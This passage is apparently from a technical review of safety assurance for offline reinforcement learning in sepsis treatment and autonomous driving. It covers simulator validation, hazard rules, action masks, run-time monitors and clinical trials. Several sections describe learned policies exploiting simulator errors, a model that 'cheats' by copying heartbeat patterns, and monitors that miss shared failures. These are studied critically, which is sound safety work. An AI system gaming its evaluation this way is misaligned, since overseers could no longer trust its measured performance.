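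For the offline experiment, the team used 110 of these simulated patients and kept 10 for testing. The log came from trained policies, not doctors. For each patient, the team trained a separate policy by trial and error in that patient's simulator, then recorded five runs of it with small random changes to the doses. Offline algorithms learned from these recordings and then treated the 10 test patients for 96 simulated hours, with a decision every 4.8 hours. The table gives the average organ-failure score at the end (lower is better) and the share of time with blood lactate below 4 mmol/L, the team's safety limit.

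| Policy | Final organ-failure score | Time within the lactate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that produced the log | 5.16 | 100% |
| Q-learning without a penalty, trained on 100 other patients | 9.34 | 78.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning, trained on 100 other patients | 6.98 | 84.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning with a guardian, trained on 100 other patients | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning with a guardian, trained on the test patient's own runs | 5.82 | 99.9% |

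The guardian, a simplified version of the one Yan and colleagues describe, penalises combinations of state and dose far from the centre of the log. Pessimism clearly helped, in line with the theory. The difference between the two conservative versions trained on other patients is too small to interpret with ten test patients.

None of the offline policies did as well as the policies that produced the log. The best one learned from the test patient's own simulated runs, which no doctor would have for a new patient. The policies trained on 100 other patients are closer to what a hospital could build, but a hospital would have no simulator to measure the gap in performance.

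These results compare algorithms and provide little evidence about how to treat sepsis. Wang, Kawano and colleagues state that a model can fit a patient's record well and still be wrong about treatments the patient never received. They add that a second set of hospital records wouldn't solve this, because it would also show only one course of treatment per patient. They also warn against treating *MedGym* as a validated digital twin, a model accurate enough to stand in for the real patient.

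Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, worked on a problem with fewer choices. Some patients with failing hearts receive a small pump that helps move blood into the aorta. As the heart recovers, doctors lower the pump's level step by step, and the manufacturer's instructions leave much of the timing to them. The log covers 379 patients, averaging 65.5 hours each. The policy uses the previous hour of blood pressures, heart rate and pump signals to choose one of eight pump levels for the next hour.

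The team trained a neural network to predict the patient's next hour and used it as a digital twin. They preferred this to importance sampling because many decisions appear only rarely in the records and doctors can look at a predicted course of recovery. In six-hour simulations, the learned policy earned a physiological reward of 0.687, compared with 0.557 for the doctors' recorded decisions and 0.530 for the best competing algorithm. It also made far fewer abrupt changes.

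The comparison with the doctors is probably unfair to them. The team appears to have fed the doctors' recorded pump levels into the twin as a fixed sequence. The doctors had chosen those levels in response to real patients, so the recorded decisions couldn't adapt when a simulated patient took a different course, whereas the learned policy could respond at every step. Log replay has the same problem in driving simulation, where the recorded traffic can't react to the simulated car.

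The twin is also least accurate when the pump level changes, which is when accuracy matters most. Its average error was 7.47 when the level changed, about 50% larger than the 4.90 when it stayed the same. The log contains very few records of unstable patients at low pump levels, so the twin has little basis for predicting what happens if a policy lowers the pump level too soon. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care doctors have not yet reviewed their measures of stability and successful weaning. The pump's manufacturer, Abiomed, partly funded the work.

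### When one log trains both the policy and the simulator

According to their pseudocode, Tumay and colleagues trained the policy in the same digital twin that they then used to evaluate it. If $V(\pi)$ is a policy's true value, the twin's estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = V(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

where $e(\pi)$ is the twin's error for that policy. As with Yan and colleagues' sepsis policy, training favours policies with a large positive error, and testing in the same twin repeats that error. A penalty for unfamiliar states, like the one this team used, limits the damage but can't measure it.

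The policy can be tested in a second simulator fitted to different patients from the same hospital. This removes much of the chance error, because a random error in the first simulator is unlikely to recur in the second.

Testing a policy in a simulator does not remove confounding if the simulator was fitted to confounded records. In the invented example from the previous section, a useless treatment seemed to double mortality because the log omitted severity. A simulator fitted to that log will reproduce the false effect, and so will a second one fitted to other patients treated in the same way. Both will fit the records perfectly, yet the policy that scores best in each will be to treat nobody.

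Lin and colleagues' driving experiment falls between these cases. The training drives came from scenes recorded in Singapore, and the team also tested on scenes from Boston that were not used in training. But the same simulator generated the training drives and scored the test, so a planner could still benefit from a fault in how the simulator draws or moves cars.

A better simulator is based partly on knowledge from outside the log. The laws of motion limit how fast a car can stop, whatever the recorded drivers did, and known physiology similarly constrains the diabetes simulator used in the experiment on time steps. Sepsis has no comparably well-tested equations, so a closed-loop result there deserves much less weight.

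### Validating the simulator

To validate the simulator, the developer first runs the recorded doctors' or drivers' behaviour in it and compares the resulting deaths, injuries or near misses with those in unseen records. The developer also needs to break down the errors by whether and how the action changed, as Tumay and colleagues did with changes in pump level. Patients change slowly and doctors often leave a setting alone for hours, so a model can have a low average error just by predicting that the current state will continue. Tumay and colleagues mention that their model learned to "cheat" by copying observed heartbeat patterns.

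As well as matching the records, a simulator should correctly predict the results of deliberate changes, because the new policy will do things that the records don't contain. A medical team can simulate both arms of a completed randomised trial and check whether the simulator reproduces the difference in outcomes. A driving team can stage the same cut-in on a test track and in the simulator, with the same software, and compare the braking and the closest distance between the vehicles. Either team can also write down the range of results the simulator predicts before each small real-world trial. If the real results keep falling outside that range, the team shouldn't use the simulator to justify the next step.

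Rare events should be checked separately. For each serious hazard, the developer should report how many real examples the simulated ones are based on and who chose the details of the rest. Passing a few scenes is weak evidence of safety. If a policy passes ten independent safety-critical scenes without a failure, a true failure rate of up to about 26% is still plausible at 95% confidence.

Testers deliberately run far more dangerous scenes than a car would meet on the road, so they also have to convert the results back. The expected number of collisions per mile is

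$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is how often hazard $k$ occurs per mile and $p_k$ is the share of simulated cases that end in a collision. If a sharp cut-in happens once every 2,000 miles and the policy collides in 1% of simulated cut-ins, this hazard contributes one collision every 200,000 miles. The simulator supplies only $p_k$. If its drivers are too courteous and the true share is 3%, the real figure is one every 67,000 miles. A hazard that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum, however common it is.

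Finally, developers can check whether the policy benefits from the simulator's mistakes by measuring how far its simulated states and actions lie from the log. In *MedGym*, Q-learning without a penalty strayed furthest and the guarded version stayed closest, which fits their order in the lactate results. Doctors or safety drivers should also review the highest-scoring simulated cases, because an exploited error will often look strange, such as a patient who recovers within minutes of a dose that takes hours to work.

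Developers should also run the policy in a second simulator, built by other people with different methods, and compare it there with the recorded behaviour or a simple clone of that behaviour. If every policy scores a little lower, the second simulator may just be harder. If only the learned policy's score drops sharply, the policy has probably learned something about the first simulator that isn't true of patients or traffic.

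## Identifying hazards and limiting the policy's actions

A policy can score well on average in simulation and still occasionally do something dangerous. Developers therefore also identify a harm, list the decisions that could lead to it, and restrict the policy so that it rarely or never makes those decisions.

### From a harm to a testable requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence in the full process.

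In one of the York examples, the harm is that a car approaching a pedestrian crossing hits someone. From 50 metres away, the component that detects objects must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Engineers can't test a neural network against "correct position", so they make it measurable by requiring that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

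AMLAS takes the system-level requirements as given and was written mainly for supervised learning, where engineers can compare each output with a correct answer. Engineers have no list of correct doses for a treatment policy, and a dose that is harmless once may be dangerous when repeated. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) therefore applies the requirements to whole sequences of actions. Under this approach, a separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the policy.

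The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that learns by trial and error rather than by offline reinforcement learning, but its test results are relevant to any learned policy.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 random starts) | Verifiers' tests (500 random starts) | Verifiers' tests (250 starts near the obstacle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
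| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements when it started at random positions but missed two of them when it started close to the obstacle. Even the passes are doubtful, because the 60.2% result has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20. Translating requirements into formal logic can also introduce mistakes. As printed, one of the formal properties requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions, because it mixes up the codes for the obstacle and the goal. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint, but someone has to check for such errors.

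### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

York researcher Yan Jia applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician and found that no hard rules stopped the software from making obviously dangerous recommendations, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). Festor, Jia and colleagues, including creators of the AI Clinician, then used the literature and doctors' judgement to define four hazardous scenarios in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022).

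In the table, blood pressure refers to mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure is measured in a large vein near the heart and is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in mmHg.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Decision points in this condition | Clinicians took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
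| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid level (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Scenario D concerns excess fluid, which can contribute to organ failure. The policy would add to this harm by recommending its highest fluid level to a patient who already has too much fluid. The team defined "too much" using three measurements, so a tester can search the log for such patients and count how often the policy recommends that level for them.

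Clinicians took a hazardous action at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. (The rows add up to 22,489. One decision can fall into two scenarios, but a difference of exactly 1,000 may also be a misprint.) At the same decision points, the original AI Clinician recommended a hazardous action 20,079 times. After it was retrained with a penalty for these actions, it recommended them 18,929 times.

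Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction compared with clinicians, but the reduction is only about 6% compared with the original policy, and nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remain. The comparison also has no maximum acceptable rate, so it can show that one version is better than another but not that either is safe enough.

### Why a penalty doesn't forbid an action

To retrain the policy, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician's recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios. They found the figure of 30 by trial and error. If $\hat Q$ is the estimated value before the penalty for the current step, the policy still recommends a hazardous action $a_h$ whenever

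$$\hat Q(s,a_h) - 30 > \max_{a \neq a_h} \hat Q(s,a)$$

On the AI Clinician's original scale of ±100, 30 points correspond to 15 percentage points of mortality. The policy will still choose a hazardous dose if it appears to reduce mortality by more than that. This apparent benefit may be due to chance, since an average over five patients can easily be off by 33 points.

Grouping patients weakens the penalty further. The original AI Clinician sorts patient conditions into 750 types and makes one recommendation for each. If the retrained version does the same, and one in five patients of some type has a blood pressure below 55, the penalty for leaving that type untreated averages only 6 points. The policy may then recommend no treatment for every patient of that type, including those for whom this is dangerous.

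A larger penalty would make hazardous actions rarer, but it can have side effects. In Noguchi and Yamamoto's driving experiment, doubling the crash penalty led to more crashes in dangerous scenes.

Festor and colleagues argue that the safer policy lost little performance, since its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates are hard to believe. If the scale is still ±100, they imply that almost nobody dies under the original policy and that about half of the clinicians' patients do. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used from the same Boston database, 21% of patients died. The estimates therefore can't show how many more patients would die because of the penalty.

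### When the clinician had a good reason

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians probably took some of the "unsafe" actions knowingly, for reasons missing from the data. For example, arteries in the brain can go into spasm after one kind of brain haemorrhage, and doctors may use vasopressors to push blood pressure unusually high, which would count as scenario B. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but some dying patients probably remained, and leaving their low blood pressure untreated would count as scenario A.

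Clinicians left patients untreated at more than half of the decision points in scenario A, and more often when the patients were otherwise less ill. This looks more like a deliberate choice to tolerate low blood pressure than thousands of oversights, though we can't tell for certain from the log. The claim that the policy is safer than clinicians therefore depends on how many of the clinicians' actions were mistakes. The study doesn't measure whether patients who received a "hazardous" treatment did worse.

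The missing reasons also matter if the four scenarios are turned into hard rules. A rule against scenario B would block a treatment that some patients with brain haemorrhage need. The software should let a doctor override such a rule and record why, which would also add the missing reason to the next log. More rules will be needed to cover other hazards. Festor and colleagues mention that a rapid infusion of fluid can be dangerous for patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs, a hazard that none of the four scenarios covers.

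### Constraints, masks and monitors

A *constraint on expected cost* gives each hazardous action a cost and limits the average total cost per patient. During training, the algorithm raises the weight of the cost until its estimate of the average falls below the limit, so nobody has to tune the weight by trial and error. But because the constraint limits only the average, a limit of 0.1 hazardous actions per patient allows either one action for every tenth patient or ten for every hundredth. The algorithm also estimates the average from the log or a simulator, with all the problems of off-policy evaluation.

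An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(x)} \hat Q(s,a)$$

$\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of actions allowed for a patient with measurements $x$. The mask uses the patient's own blood pressure, so grouping patients doesn't weaken it. For someone who meets the conditions of both B and D, it removes the highest level of each drug, leaving 16 of the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. Training-time pessimism, by contrast, only makes the policy less likely to choose unusual actions.

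A mask applies its rule to the measured value, even when the measurement is wrong. If a faulty sensor shows a blood pressure of 70 when the true figure is 50, the mask allows the policy to withhold treatment. Developers also need to apply the mask during training. Otherwise, the policy may choose a dose whose estimated value depends on a follow-up treatment that the mask will block.

A *run-time monitor* is separate software that checks each proposed action while the system is in use and replaces any that breaks a rule. Waymo's cars, for example, have an onboard layer that checks every path. A monitor can have its own sensors, and developers can keep it unchanged when they retrain the policy.

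| Method | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | No fixed limit on hazardous actions | – |
| Constraint on expected cost | The average cost stays below a limit | An accurate estimate of the cost from the log or a simulator |
| Action mask | The policy never selects a listed action when the measurements meet the condition | Correct and recent measurements, and a complete list |
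| Run-time monitor | The system never carries out an action that the monitor finds unsafe | Sensing, a model of what happens next, and a safe replacement |

A monitor adds little safety if it fails in the same cases as the policy. Suppose a driving policy misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If they share a camera and the monitor misses half of the pedestrians that the policy misses, both miss one in 2,000.

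### Calculating a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules precise enough for a monitor to check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules cover following other vehicles, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action.

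For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as $b_{\text{lead}}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\text{own}}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

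Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

which is a gap of about two seconds.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is short. Before a car can hit the one in front, the gap has to fall below $d_{\min}$. When it first does, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop, even in the worst case. If it responds as required, it either regains a safe gap or stops without contact, and the same argument applies when it sets off again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for this case and for cars driving towards each other.

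The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 45.4 metres, and a rear car that kept the calculated 40.4 metres could hit the front car at about 6 m/s. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 58.8 metres. Assuming extreme values everywhere would be safer, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every car ahead as if it might stop instantly would prevent normal traffic flow. The distance and speeds also come from sensors, so the proof doesn't help if the rear car fails to detect the one ahead.

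RSS can't stop another driver from cutting into the safe gap. In the invented cut-in from the section on simulation, the silver car pulls in 8 metres ahead at 15 m/s, but the RSS formula requires a gap of about 51 metres. In log replay, the policy under test braked too late to avoid a collision. A monitor that made it brake at 4 m/s² after half a second would have prevented the collision, with the cars about 2.4 metres apart at their closest.

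Rules can also cover dangers missing from the log, such as the children hidden by parked cars in the earlier example. Engineers can set a speed limit near parked cars from the car's stopping distance, without using the log. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², a car can stop for a child who steps out 10 metres ahead only if it is travelling at about 7 m/s (26 km/h) or less.

### Falling back to a safe state

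When a monitor rejects the planned path, the system needs a fallback. In driving, the last resort is usually a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state (normally a stop) that keeps the risk of a crash as low as possible when the car can't continue its trip. After a minor fault, the car might drive to a parking space. If it has lost most of its sensors, it may only be able to brake in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous, so developers have to assess the hazards of each fallback too. The section on vehicle regulators covers legal duties on fallback.

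*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that monitors must trigger the car's fallback before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. In the example above, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 3 metres to the required distance.

Medicine often has no safe fallback equivalent to stopping a car. Suddenly stopping a vasopressor can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, and giving no treatment is the hazard in scenarios A and C. Continuing the current dose can be just as dangerous if the patient is getting worse. An advisory system can withdraw its recommendation and display the reason to the doctor. A system that controls a pump would need a fallback that doctors have approved for that patient and an alarm that somebody will answer in time.

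### Handing the decision to a person

Deferral works best when the system can predict the problem. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Daylight fades slowly, so the car can warn the driver well in advance.

A cut-in allows no such warning. If nobody brakes, the car hits the silver car after 1.6 seconds, too soon for someone who was looking at a phone to understand the situation and act. A doctor with four hours until the next dose has more time, but may be responsible for many patients. Hawkins and colleagues also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The next section discusses how clinicians respond to advice.

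Both the detection and the human response can fail. If the system detects 90% of the situations it can't handle, and the person rescues 80% of those, 28% of all such situations still go wrong. Improving the handover can't help with the 10% the system misses, because nobody receives a warning.

Unfamiliar states are a serious problem for offline reinforcement learning. PROP-RL, for example, defers to doctors when it estimates that the choice of action makes little difference. In an unfamiliar state, the estimated difference may be large and wrong, in which case the system wouldn't defer.

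### Recognising unfamiliar states

Driving models perform much worse in unfamiliar states. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports results on Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them. The driving model SimLingo succeeded on 79.3% of the ordinary routes but only 55.0% of the unusual ones. Across seven models, performance fell by 16.3% on average.

Some detectors measure how far a new state is from the training data. Others compare several models and switch to a cautious controller when the models disagree too much. Both methods can miss hazards, because a patient with a brain haemorrhage may have ordinary values for every recorded variable, and models trained on the same log may make the same mistake. Developers can set the alarm threshold to give a known error rate, but this rate holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

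False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A detector that checks ten planner decisions a second and wrongly flags 5% of them would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a false alarm would occur about every 17 minutes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates monitors on both missed errors and needless interventions. Sparse data makes this trade-off harder. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) explains that when measurements arrive intermittently, uncertainty about the future grows quickly and the monitor becomes overcautious. The same would apply on a hospital ward where blood tests are hours apart.

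*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a different monitor for driving models that describe their intended manoeuvre in words before producing a path. It checks whether the path matches the description. This can catch a model that describes stopping but produces a path that continues ahead. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian and both the description and the path continue ahead, the monitor will miss the error because the two match.

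Checking an action's consequences avoids having to decide whether the state is unfamiliar. *AutoAgent0* adds a second detection system to an existing planner and tests each proposed path for collisions, road departures and other faults. If every path fails, a language model picks from a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as braking, passing or reversing, and the same rules check the result. This raised success rates for all three planners on Fail2Drive and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Sometimes the car found no acceptable manoeuvre and stopped.

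The result is encouraging but comes entirely from simulation. The team also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for this benchmark, so part of the gain may come from better detection of these hazards. A stricter test would leave a whole category out of the training data, such as animals on the road or patients with heart failure, and measure how often the system detects the danger in time. This would still cover only the categories that the test's designers thought to leave out.

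## Testing with patients: silent running, supervised use and randomised trials

Hard limits can block anticipated hazards, but only testing with patients can show whether following the policy helps them. Hospitals can do this testing in steps and use each step to answer a different question.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Reasons not to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the policy runs on live data and nobody treating the patient sees its advice | Whether data arrive complete and on time, and whether the advice looks plausible | Outcomes under the policy | Late or missing inputs change the advice, or reviewers find hazardous doses more often than a preset limit |
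| Simulation suite: doctors treat mannequins with the policy's help | Whether doctors catch bad advice | How they behave with real patients on a busy night | Doctors accept too much unsafe advice, or reject nearly all of the unusual advice |
| Supervised use: doctors on duty see the advice and decide | How often they read, follow and override it, and harms that are common | Whether patients do better | Reviewers trace a serious injury to the advice, or doctors stop checking it |
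| Randomised trial: chance decides who gets care with the policy | The difference in outcomes | Whether the result holds in very different hospitals | An independent board finds harm at an interim analysis |

### Silent running

Silent running, also called shadow mode, mostly tests the data pipeline. For example, a hospital archive may file a lactate result under 2:00 PM, when the nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory released it at 2:50. A policy trained on the archive would have had the result at 2:00, but on the ward it would have to use the previous result until 2:50.

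Differences in units also cause problems. Hospitals express doses of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, as either the pure drug or its salt, and the salt figure is about twice the pure-drug figure. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), which describes a trial discussed below, specifies that all the trial's hospitals use the pure-drug figure. A policy that receives doses in the wrong convention will treat every patient as if she were on half or double her real dose.

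Reviewers can also judge whether the advice is plausible, ideally by comparing the policy's doses with the treating doctors' doses without knowing which are which. If the policy recommends something hazardous once in 500 decisions, reviewers need to check about 1,500 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hazardous recommendation.

Silent running can't show how patients would fare under the policy, however long it lasts, because nobody acts on the recommendations. If the policy advises a second drug at 2 PM and the doctor starts it at 6 PM, the patient's outcome reflects the 6 PM start. Comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy against the rest brings back the confounding described earlier. Silent running does, however, produce a new log that the software has not influenced.

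### The AI Clinician's bedside studies

Imperial College London registered two studies of the AI Clinician in NHS hospitals. According to TrialX's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, the first study, XP1 (NCT05287477), would run the tool in shadow mode in two NHS trusts and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. A second stage would show clinicians the recommendations to test whether they accepted the tool and whether it worked technically.

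ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes XP1 a little differently, as showing batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. That let the team build the connection to live records and check the algorithm on current British patients without affecting anyone's care. The check mattered because the training records came from Boston and ended in 2012. The second study, XP2 (NCT05748301), would then run the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units.

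The team doesn't appear to have published results from either study, which would leave the best-known policy in the field without public bedside data eight years after its first paper. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry record, gives a planned enrolment of 64, a completion date of June 2023 and a status of "unknown". The entry was last updated in February 2023. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists XP1 as still enrolling. An out-of-date registry entry isn't evidence that anything went wrong.

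XP2 was an observational study that did not randomise who got the advice, so it could not have shown a benefit. If the 64 were patients and none was harmed, a harm rate of up to about 4.6% would still be plausible at 95% confidence.

### Do doctors reject unsafe advice?

The safety argument for an advisory system depends heavily on the doctor, and the AI Clinician's team has published more about the doctor's role than about using the system at the bedside.

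In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for cases shown on a computer, drawn from 24 patient scenarios. Some cases came with the AI Clinician's suggested doses, with or without an explanation of which measurements mattered most. The suggestions clearly shifted what doctors prescribed. Adding an explanation didn't shift prescriptions further, and how useful doctors found the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations influenced them.

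The next experiments took place in a physical simulation suite. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 doctors each assessed six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin in the bed and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw a recommendation that was either safe or unsafe. Doctors who piloted the cases had agreed with these labels 93% of the time. The participants looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which is encouraging, but they didn't look any longer at the explanations meant to help them spot the problem. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a simulation study of what makes doctors trust or question the advice, with 40 doctors of different seniority.

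Doctors are probably a weaker safeguard in practice than these experiments suggest. The unsafe recommendations in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) were designed to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel of intensivists checked them. Doctors can easily catch a recommendation to withhold all treatment from a patient in deep shock, but not a dose that is moderately too high for a particular patient. Nobody can confidently label such a dose unsafe, because doctors disagree about the right dose.

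The same paper raises what I think is the harder problem for any such safeguard. A policy that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something doctors wouldn't have done, and the doctor must then judge whether the advice is better or dangerous, possibly without an explanation. If she rejects all unusual advice, she blocks the benefit along with the errors. Tests in a simulation suite therefore need to measure both the share of unsafe advice that doctors reject and the share of good but surprising advice that they accept.

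Even a high rejection rate leaves some risk. About 2% of the original AI Clinician's recommendations fell into the four hazardous scenarios described in the previous section. If doctors rejected 90% of those, one decision in 500 would still be hazardous. With 18 decisions per patient, about one patient in 28 would be affected.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

The most prominent recent result for offline reinforcement learning in medicine concerns a simpler decision, when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Guidelines suggest adding it as a second drug if norepinephrine alone doesn't maintain blood pressure, but they don't say exactly when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 10,217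 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

The team divided up to 120 hours of each stay into one-hour steps. At each step the policy decided only whether to start vasopressin, not the dose. *OVISS*, a critique on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive care research, lists the rewards. The policy lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each hour the patient survived. It also gained 3 points if the organ-failure score fell within the next few hours, and 1 point each if lactate fell, the norepinephrine dose fell or low blood pressure recovered in that time.

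The rule recommended vasopressin much more often than the doctors gave it. These figures are for the external hospitals, and the medians cover only the patients who started the drug.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure (SOFA) score | 9 | 7 |
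| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the California patients held back from training, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

The headline result came from a different analysis. For each hour, the team recorded whether the doctor had followed the rule's advice, then compared the odds of death when care matched the advice with the odds when it did not, using weights to adjust for the patient's recorded condition. The odds ratio for matching care was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died in hospital so, taken at face value, the result corresponds to a fall in mortality from roughly 40% to 35%, which would be a very large effect for a drug that hospitals already stock.

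The log contains few examples of what the rule recommends. Only 908 of the 3,608 California patients received vasopressin during shock, so the data behind the rule contain about 908 examples of starting the drug, mostly in sicker patients. In the evaluation data, there were 2,362 patients for whom doctors started the drug and the rule also recommended starting it, but the timing matched to the hour for only 338 of them (14%).

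### The confounding checks in OVISS

Kalimouttou and colleagues ran more checks than most researchers do in studies of this kind. Their E-value, the strength an unrecorded factor would need to explain away the result, is 1.46. A strength of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. Both values are low for intensive care. The records left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, and either factor could plausibly be that strong.

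They also ran two negative controls, and neither showed a clear association, but I don't find these very reassuring. One used death in odd-numbered versus even-numbered hours as an outcome that treatment shouldn't affect. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours, so this control could pass even with severe confounding by hidden severity. The other tested a rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. If early vasopressin saves lives, this is a strange choice for a treatment with no effect, and the odds ratio for death of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30) doesn't suggest a benefit.

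The main estimate was also sensitive to how the team set up the problem:

- With two-hour steps, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant.
- The same happened when every component of the reward got equal weight.
- With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).
- After adjustment for differences between hospitals and units, the odds ratio in the largest external dataset was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

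One secondary result looks too precise. Matching the rule was associated with an odds ratio of 0.47 for needing a kidney machine, with an interval of only 0.46 to 0.49. Fewer than half as many patients needed a kidney machine as died, so this interval should be wider than the one for death, but it is far narrower. Either the method understated the uncertainty or something else is wrong with the estimate.

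### What the critics said

Hrishee Vaidya's critique for The Bottom Line, written with advice from Tom Frost, focuses on the method. (They appear to be two of the three researchers behind the insulin study on time steps.) The algorithm took its maximum over both actions without penalising choices that doctors never made in a given state, so nothing restrained the overestimation described in the section on training. The paper doesn't report how accurately the team predicted the doctors' choices, or how many extreme weights they capped.

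Vaidya also questions the reward. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. Because the reward for one hour already includes improvements over the next four to six hours, the algorithm counts some improvements twice.

He still favours testing a learned policy on real patients, with a doctor checking its decisions, but he would update the algorithm first. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, thought OVISS showed that patients do better when vasopressin starts early, as the guidelines already suggest, but not that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. A trial can test whether starting vasopressin early helps without using any machine learning.

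### How many patients a trial needs

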